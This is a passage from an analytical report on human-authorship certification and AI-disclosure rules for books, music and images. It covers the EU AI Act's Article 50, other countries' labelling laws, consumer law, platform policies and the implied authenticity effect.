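Books By People comes closest to the kosher model because it has its own mark to protect and deals with a limited number of publishers. If one certified book turned out to be AI-written, readers might doubt its other certificates too. But unlike a kosher inspector, who can visit a factory unannounced and see what goes into the food, a manuscript reviewer starts after the book is written and sees only what the author chose to keep.

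False claims are harder to hide under the German label than under the author-run schemes, because a publisher's editors, designers and illustrators see the work in progress. Several people would need to stay silent, and an illustrator who lost a commission to an image generator would have a reason to complain. This safeguard is weaker for the text, because an author can use AI at home without anyone at the publisher knowing.

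Human Authored does best on legal sanctions and worst on detection. Stronger penalties can't fully make up for weak detection, because even doubled damages won't deter a liar who is confident that nobody will check.

### Whether a certificate raises sales

In March 2026 Friedman wrote that no study had shown that certification raises a book's market value, and no later study seems to have shown it either. She also thought publishers weren't eager to certify their books, though 18 German-language publishers have since shown some interest. When she asked the founder of Verify My Writing why writers pay for a seal that agents, publishers and retailers don't require, he mentioned pride and standing out in the market.

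How widely a mark is used is poor evidence of how much it raises sales, because a mark that is free or costs $10 can be worth having even if it sells few extra books. In the earlier example, $1,200 of a book's $20,000 revenue depends on whether readers think a person wrote it. If readers already think there is a 90% chance that a person did, a mark that convinced them all would add $120. That is twelve times the $10 fee but only 0.6% of the book's revenue, so a researcher would need sales data for a great many books to detect it.

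## Laws and platform rules that require AI disclosure

Laws and platform rules on AI disclosure bind authors whether or not they apply for a certificate. These rules create three duties. Companies that supply AI tools must put a machine-readable signal into whatever the tools produce. People who publish AI output must include a notice that readers or viewers can see or hear. Consumer law, which is much older than generative AI, prohibits all sellers from making false claims.

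Suppose a German author uses a language model to write a fantasy novel and an image generator to draw a dragon for the cover. The suppliers of both tools must mark their output. European law doesn't require the author to tell readers that she used AI for this kind of text or image, but she may not print "written without AI" on the cover.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains both the duty to mark and the duty to tell the public, and has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave makers of tools already on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer tools had to do so at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that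 the extension did not cover the duty to tell the public. Both duties are therefore fully in force in December 2026.

#### Pictures, recordings and songs

The duty to tell the public covers only deepfakes and certain texts, and only when someone uses AI professionally. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. An item can be a deepfake even if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

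Under this definition, an AI-generated photograph of an invented author on the back of a novel probably needs a notice, even though an AI-written novel doesn't. The same probably applies to AI-generated publicity photographs of an invented band like the Velvet Sundown. The Commission gives an AI-made cartoon as an example of something that isn't a deepfake, so an AI picture that looks like a watercolour would usually need no notice, and the rule wouldn't help buyers who pay extra for hand-painted ones.

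Deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a lighter notice that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The Commission includes in this group AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists. The notice must still be clear and reach listeners by the time they first hear the song, so a line buried in the credits may not be enough. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

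#### Text

AI-written text needs a notice only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. The Commission lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" among the texts that fall outside the rule. Product descriptions usually fall outside it too, unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety. None of the 2,880 AI-heavy novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues found on Amazon would need a notice under this rule. Friedrichsen and colleagues write that AI can also produce a song's lyrics or backing track without a label.

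Even a text on a matter of public interest is exempt if it meets two conditions. First, a person with relevant knowledge, or an editor with the power to reject the text, must have examined its substance. Second, a named person or organisation must take legal responsibility for publishing it. The examination must include at least a check of the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has approved the text.

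The Commission's example of a text that fails this test is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed. But an author who knows the subject could apparently review such a book herself, take responsibility for it and sell it without a notice. Most of the AI-assisted articles in the newspaper study described earlier would presumably also be exempt in Europe if an editor had checked them properly.

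The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop false information, because a careful editor can catch errors whether a person or an AI made them. It does little to help a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the article, since a checked AI article and a human-written one look the same.

#### The code of practice and the fines

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with Article 50. It has one part for makers of AI tools and one for publishers of AI content, who may use a set of EU icons as labels. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

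About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Getty Images, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission updates its list as more organisations join, but Suno, Midjourney, Amazon, Spotify and Etsy are not on it. They may comply in other ways, but the companies that sell most of the undisclosed AI books and songs have not promised to follow the code.

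*Article 99* of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 50. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies (INNOQ, *Article 99*). A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for a breach, while a self-published author who counts as a small business and has an annual turnover of €20,000 could be fined at most €600.

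That limit is too low to deter small sellers. Suppose the author sells unchecked medicine guides written entirely by AI, and an AI notice would cost her 6% of her sales, or €1,200. She would gain by hiding the AI use even if the authorities fined her the maximum every year. Hiding it would be a bad choice only if she risked something else, such as losing her account with a bookseller.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, and the EU's AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account, under the provision quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A human illustrator could therefore report a rival even if she had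 not lost money, though she would still need evidence.

### Rules in other countries

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest. They cover text, pictures, sound and video, and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, describes penalties under the measures for removing labels and for presenting human work as AI-generated. Uploaders must declare AI content, and platforms must look for signs of undeclared AI use. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the work is AI-generated. If it finds only traces of AI, it must label the work as suspected AI.

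Chinese toolmakers may supply output without a visible label if the customer asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The toolmaker must then keep a record for at least six months. An official who suspects a seller could compare that record with the seller's listing. The European rules have no equivalent check.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI services to tell users that the service uses generative AI and to label the output. But a studio or illustrator who uses such a service to make something counts as a user and has no duty under this rule. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

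California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed a hidden mark in the pictures, video and sound the systems generate, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own output. The act doesn't cover text, and it doesn't require sellers to disclose that a picture they post is AI-generated. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start to 2 August 2026 and requires large online platforms, from 2027, to tell users when a file carries provenance data.

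New York's law on synthetic performers applies directly to sellers, but only in advertising. Anyone who produces an advertisement and knows it shows an AI-generated person who seems to be a real performer must clearly disclose that the person is AI-generated. The law took effect in June 2026. It exempts audio advertisements, and also advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the performer in a way consistent with the work itself. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is little for a national campaign but could matter to a local shop.

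| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, duty to mark | Toolmakers | Text, pictures, sound, video | August 2026, or December for older tools | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, duty to tell | Professional users | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | August 2026 | The same |
| China | Toolmakers, platforms and uploaders | Text, pictures, sound, video | September 2025 | Set by existing internet laws |
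| South Korea | AI service companies | Output of generative AI | January 2026 | Up to 30 million won |
| California | Makers of large AI systems | Pictures, sound, video | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York | Producers of advertisements | AI-generated performers | June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 |

Only China's rules would clearly make the seller of an ordinary AI-written novel tell readers how it was written.

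### False claims under consumer law

Consumer law doesn't mention AI, but it can still apply to false claims that a work is human-made. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and it presumes that express claims matter. A "100% human-written" label on an AI-written book would therefore be easy to classify as deceptive, at least in principle.

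The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading consumers about how a product was made, which includes falsely claiming that a person made it. When several countries take coordinated action, the maximum fine is at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. According to the Commission's AI Act guidelines, labeling a deepfake does not excuse an advertisement that is misleading in other ways.

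It is much harder to bring a case against a seller who says nothing about using AI. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive, but the authority must show that buyers would have assumed a human made the work and that knowing the truth would have affected their decision. The seller could cite Abel and Johnson's experiment, in which readers offered the same amount whether or not they knew that ChatGPT had written the story. A regulator could cite Friedrichsen and colleagues' study, in which listeners would pay less for pop songs once they knew AI had made them. Uncertainty about the premium therefore makes these cases harder to prove.

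The best-known American cases about passing off machines as people involve messaging and dating services. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Los Angeles District Attorney's office took action against NGL, an app for anonymous messages popular with teenagers. They alleged that it sent users fake messages that seemed to come from friends, then sold subscriptions that promised to reveal the senders. The company agreed to pay $5 million. In 2016 the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison settled a case over fake female profiles that had lured men into paying for memberships. Regulators don't seem to have brought a comparable case over a book, song or picture falsely sold as human-made.

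One reason may be that each buyer loses little. If the human-made premium on a $5 ebook is 6%, a deceived reader has overpaid by 30 cents, and 4,000 deceived readers have overpaid by $1,200 in total, which is too little for a lawyer to take the case on its own. The NGL case was worth bringing because users had paid for subscriptions they would not otherwise have bought, and many of those users were children.

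Rival authors lose more than readers do, but American trademark law gives them a weak claim. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company copied an old television series and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court held that, in a false-origin claim, the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them. Several lower courts have since applied similar reasoning to false-advertising claims about authorship. A human novelist who sued over a rival's invented author would have to overcome those decisions, perhaps by arguing that "written without AI" describes how the book was made, not who wrote it.

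Under a Federal Trade Commission rule in effect since October 2024, a business that knowingly uses testimonials from people who don't exist risks a civil penalty for each violation. The rule covers an invented reader who praises a novel but not an invented author, so if a publisher makes up the author, the commission has to prove deception in the ordinary way.

### What platforms ask and what buyers see

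Platforms can reach small sellers more easily than governments can, because they can remove a listing without going to court. But they often ask sellers for information that they don't show buyers. As described earlier, Amazon asks authors about AI-generated text and doesn't pass the answer on. Its audiobook service, Audible, does list the narrator as "Virtual Voice" when a synthetic voice reads a book, so a customer can learn that a machine is reading the book without learning that a machine wrote it.

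| Platform | What sellers must do | What buyers see | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ebooks | Tell Amazon about AI-generated content | Nothing | Amazon can remove the book |
| Etsy | Say in the listing if they used AI to create the item | The seller's own statement | Etsy can remove the listing |
| Spotify | Nothing, though they may supply AI credits | Credits, where supplied | No penalty for silence |
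| Bandcamp | Keep out music made wholly or largely by AI | No label | Bandcamp can remove music on suspicion |
| YouTube | Declare realistic scenes made or altered with AI | A label on or below the video | Added labels, removal or loss of advertising income |
| DeviantArt | Label AI-made pictures | "Created with AI tools" | The site adds the label if the metadata shows AI |

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, also allows AI-generated work. Since 2024 it has classified items by the seller's role in making them, and an image generated from the seller's own prompt can count as "designed by" the seller. The seller should disclose the use of AI in the description, but shoppers who look only at the photo and category won't see the disclosure.

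Spotify lets record labels and distributors supply AI credits but doesn't require them. It enforces rules against impersonation and spam, and said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous year. A fictional singer breaks neither rule if the songs don't copy anyone and real listeners play them.

Some sites separate AI work from other work. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, asks uploaders to tick a box for AI-generated pictures, lets users filter them out and ranks them separately. Ticking the box keeps a picture out of the main rankings, which gives uploaders a reason not to tick it.

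Bans on AI-generated work vary in severity. The Chinese art site Graffiti Kingdom prohibited AI-generated pictures in February 2023 and also reviewed earlier uploads, but the users it sanctioned kept their accounts and their other pictures. An illustrator caught uploading one AI picture therefore lost little more than that picture.

Automatic labels can also flag honest people's work. In 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after photographers complained that small edits to real photographs had triggered the old label. The new wording is vaguer, so it is less likely to be wrong but gives buyers less information.

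### How often sellers and platforms comply

The European duties are too new for compliance figures, so the best evidence comes from just before they began. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used AI image generators, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found that 38% adequately marked their output in a machine-readable way and only 18% added a visible deepfake label. The tools had no legal duty to do either at the time, and some have probably started since.

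Marks on AI-generated content also have to survive being posted to a platform. In October 2025 the news site Indicator reported that it had published 516 AI-generated posts on several large social networks without disclosing their origin, and that the networks had labelled only 30% of them. The platforms had promised to label such content, and some of the posts were made with AI tools from the companies that run those platforms.

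In February 2026 China's internet regulator said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This shows that the rules are enforced to some extent, but without an estimate of how much unlabelled content there was, it doesn't show whether most uploaders obey them.

Sellers do disclose AI use in some markets. Since 2024, Steam, the largest store for computer games, has required developers to describe their AI-generated content and has published the descriptions on each game's page. An analysis in July 2025 found that about a fifth of that year's new games had one. Developers may be more willing to disclose because the form lets them explain what they used AI for, and because many players apparently don't mind. The figure excludes games whose developers used AI without disclosing it.

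### When labels make unlabelled work look human

Labeling some AI work changes how people see unlabeled work. If buyers know that a shop requires labels on AI books, they may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the book, even if many sellers ignore the rule. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the implied authenticity effect.

A disclosure rule gives buyers some reason to infer that unlabelled work is human-made. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 books are AI-written and a new rule makes half of the AI sellers add a label. Of the 900 books still unlabelled, 800 are human-written, so the chance that an unlabelled book is human-written rises from 80% to 89%. If the full human-made premium is $6,000 a book, the extra amount that informed buyers would pay for an unlabelled book rises from $4,800 to about $5,330. Honest authors recover part of what they lost to false claims, but sellers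 who ignored the rule also gain about $530 a book, which increases their reward for hiding AI use.

The rule does harm when buyers overestimate how many AI sellers obey it. If they think every AI seller obeys, they will pay the full $6,000 premium for every unlabelled book. They will overpay by about $670 each time, and the sellers who disobey will collect more than they did before the rule existed.

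Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect of labelling AI pictures in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the event shown had happened. For some people, three of the six AI pictures were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered belief in those pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019.

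The result is weaker for unlabelled AI pictures, the case that matters most here. Among the unlabelled pictures, belief in the real photographs rose by a statistically significant 0.024, while belief in the AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not significant. The study was too small to establish that the two rises differ. If belief did rise more for the real photographs, labels helped people trust the right pictures. The researchers also asked whether an event had happened, not who had made the picture, and a person can believe in the event while doubting the photograph.

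Older research on fact-checking supports this, though not unanimously. In 2020 experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made readers slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines that carried warnings. Another 2020 study, by Clayton and colleagues, found that "disputed" and "rated false" tags had no effect on belief in untagged headlines.

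Warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported in 2022 that warnings about deepfakes led people to disbelieve genuine videos without making them better at spotting fake ones. A shop's general notice that "some books here may be AI-written" could therefore reduce the premium for honest authors, while labels on particular books could increase it.

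The effect found in Germany is small. If belief that a person made a work rose by 0.019 and buyers valued that belief at $6,000, the seller of an unlabelled work would gain about $114. But the participants saw twelve posts in about ten minutes. Shoppers who spent years on a site that labelled AI books might rely on the labels far more, though nobody has yet measured this.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that when they added a "verified" label to some true headlines, readers stopped treating a missing warning as a sign of truth. A possible equivalent for books would be to certify human work as well as label AI work, so that buyers saw books with neither mark as unchecked. This would require a trustworthy certificate, and most existing ones rely on the author's word.

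### Whether the rules can hold

The earlier labels stayed honest when few people needed checking, when somebody could test or trace the product, and when cheaters stood to lose more than they gained. Requiring toolmakers to mark AI output fits the first condition well, because a modest number of companies make the most popular tools. Authorities can test for the marks by buying a subscription and generating a hundred pictures. The fines are large for big firms, and a toolmaker gains less by leaving out a mark than a seller does by hiding AI use.

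Marking AI output gives buyers limited protection. Someone who intends to cheat can still use her own computer to run an open model that adds no mark, or she can reword marked text. A mark in a file also doesn't help a buyer unless the shop reads it and shows the result.

AI disclosure requirements lack most of the conditions that made other labels work. They depend on millions of users to report themselves, and in Europe they exempt most of the creative work that people pay a premium for. Where they do apply, a small seller's fine is lower than the likely gain from hiding AI use, and authorities can rarely tell whether a seller who discloses nothing has used AI. The people most likely to comply are those who would not have misled anyone anyway, and they bear the loss in sales that labels can cause.

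Consumer law has the strongest sanction against false statements, but it applies only when someone has made a false statement and someone else can prove it. Organic food sellers are also prohibited from lying, but investigators could use annual inspections and sales records as evidence, whereas no AI disclosure rule requires authors to keep drafts.

Defenders of these rules can reply that the rules don't need to catch every small seller, because large firms publish much of what people read, watch and hear. These firms have lawyers, reputations to protect and enough turnover to make a 3% fine a serious threat, so an advertising agency or a news publisher will probably obey. Large firms can also make AI output easier for others to identify. Google says it has been working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on its SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act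 Code of Practice*), so a platform that learned to read one kind of mark could recognise output from several toolmakers.

The case for labelling based on marks embedded by AI tools is strongest for pictures and sound. Suppose a marketplace receives 200 AI-made pictures, 160 of them from tools that add marks, and the marks survive in three quarters of those files. The marketplace could label 120 pictures without asking the sellers. The remaining 80 would include nearly all the pictures from sellers determined to cheat, but careless and undecided sellers would no longer get the premium by default. The EU's Digital Services Act already lists prominent marking of deceptive deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take, and China requires platforms to look for AI content themselves.

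Platforms have mixed incentives to make disclosure rules work. Meta signed the European code but warned against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*. The concern is reasonable, since people who see labels everywhere may stop reading them. But platforms also earn money from the AI work they would label, and in Wu and colleagues' model they lose their incentive to catch hidden AI use as that work improves.

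Amazon sells most American ebooks, already asks every author about AI, and could run each manuscript through a detector at little cost. It would be an almost ideal place to check books for AI use, much as a kosher agency can serve millions of shoppers by inspecting a few factories. But neither the European rules on text nor the laws in California and New York require Amazon to show readers what its authors have told it.
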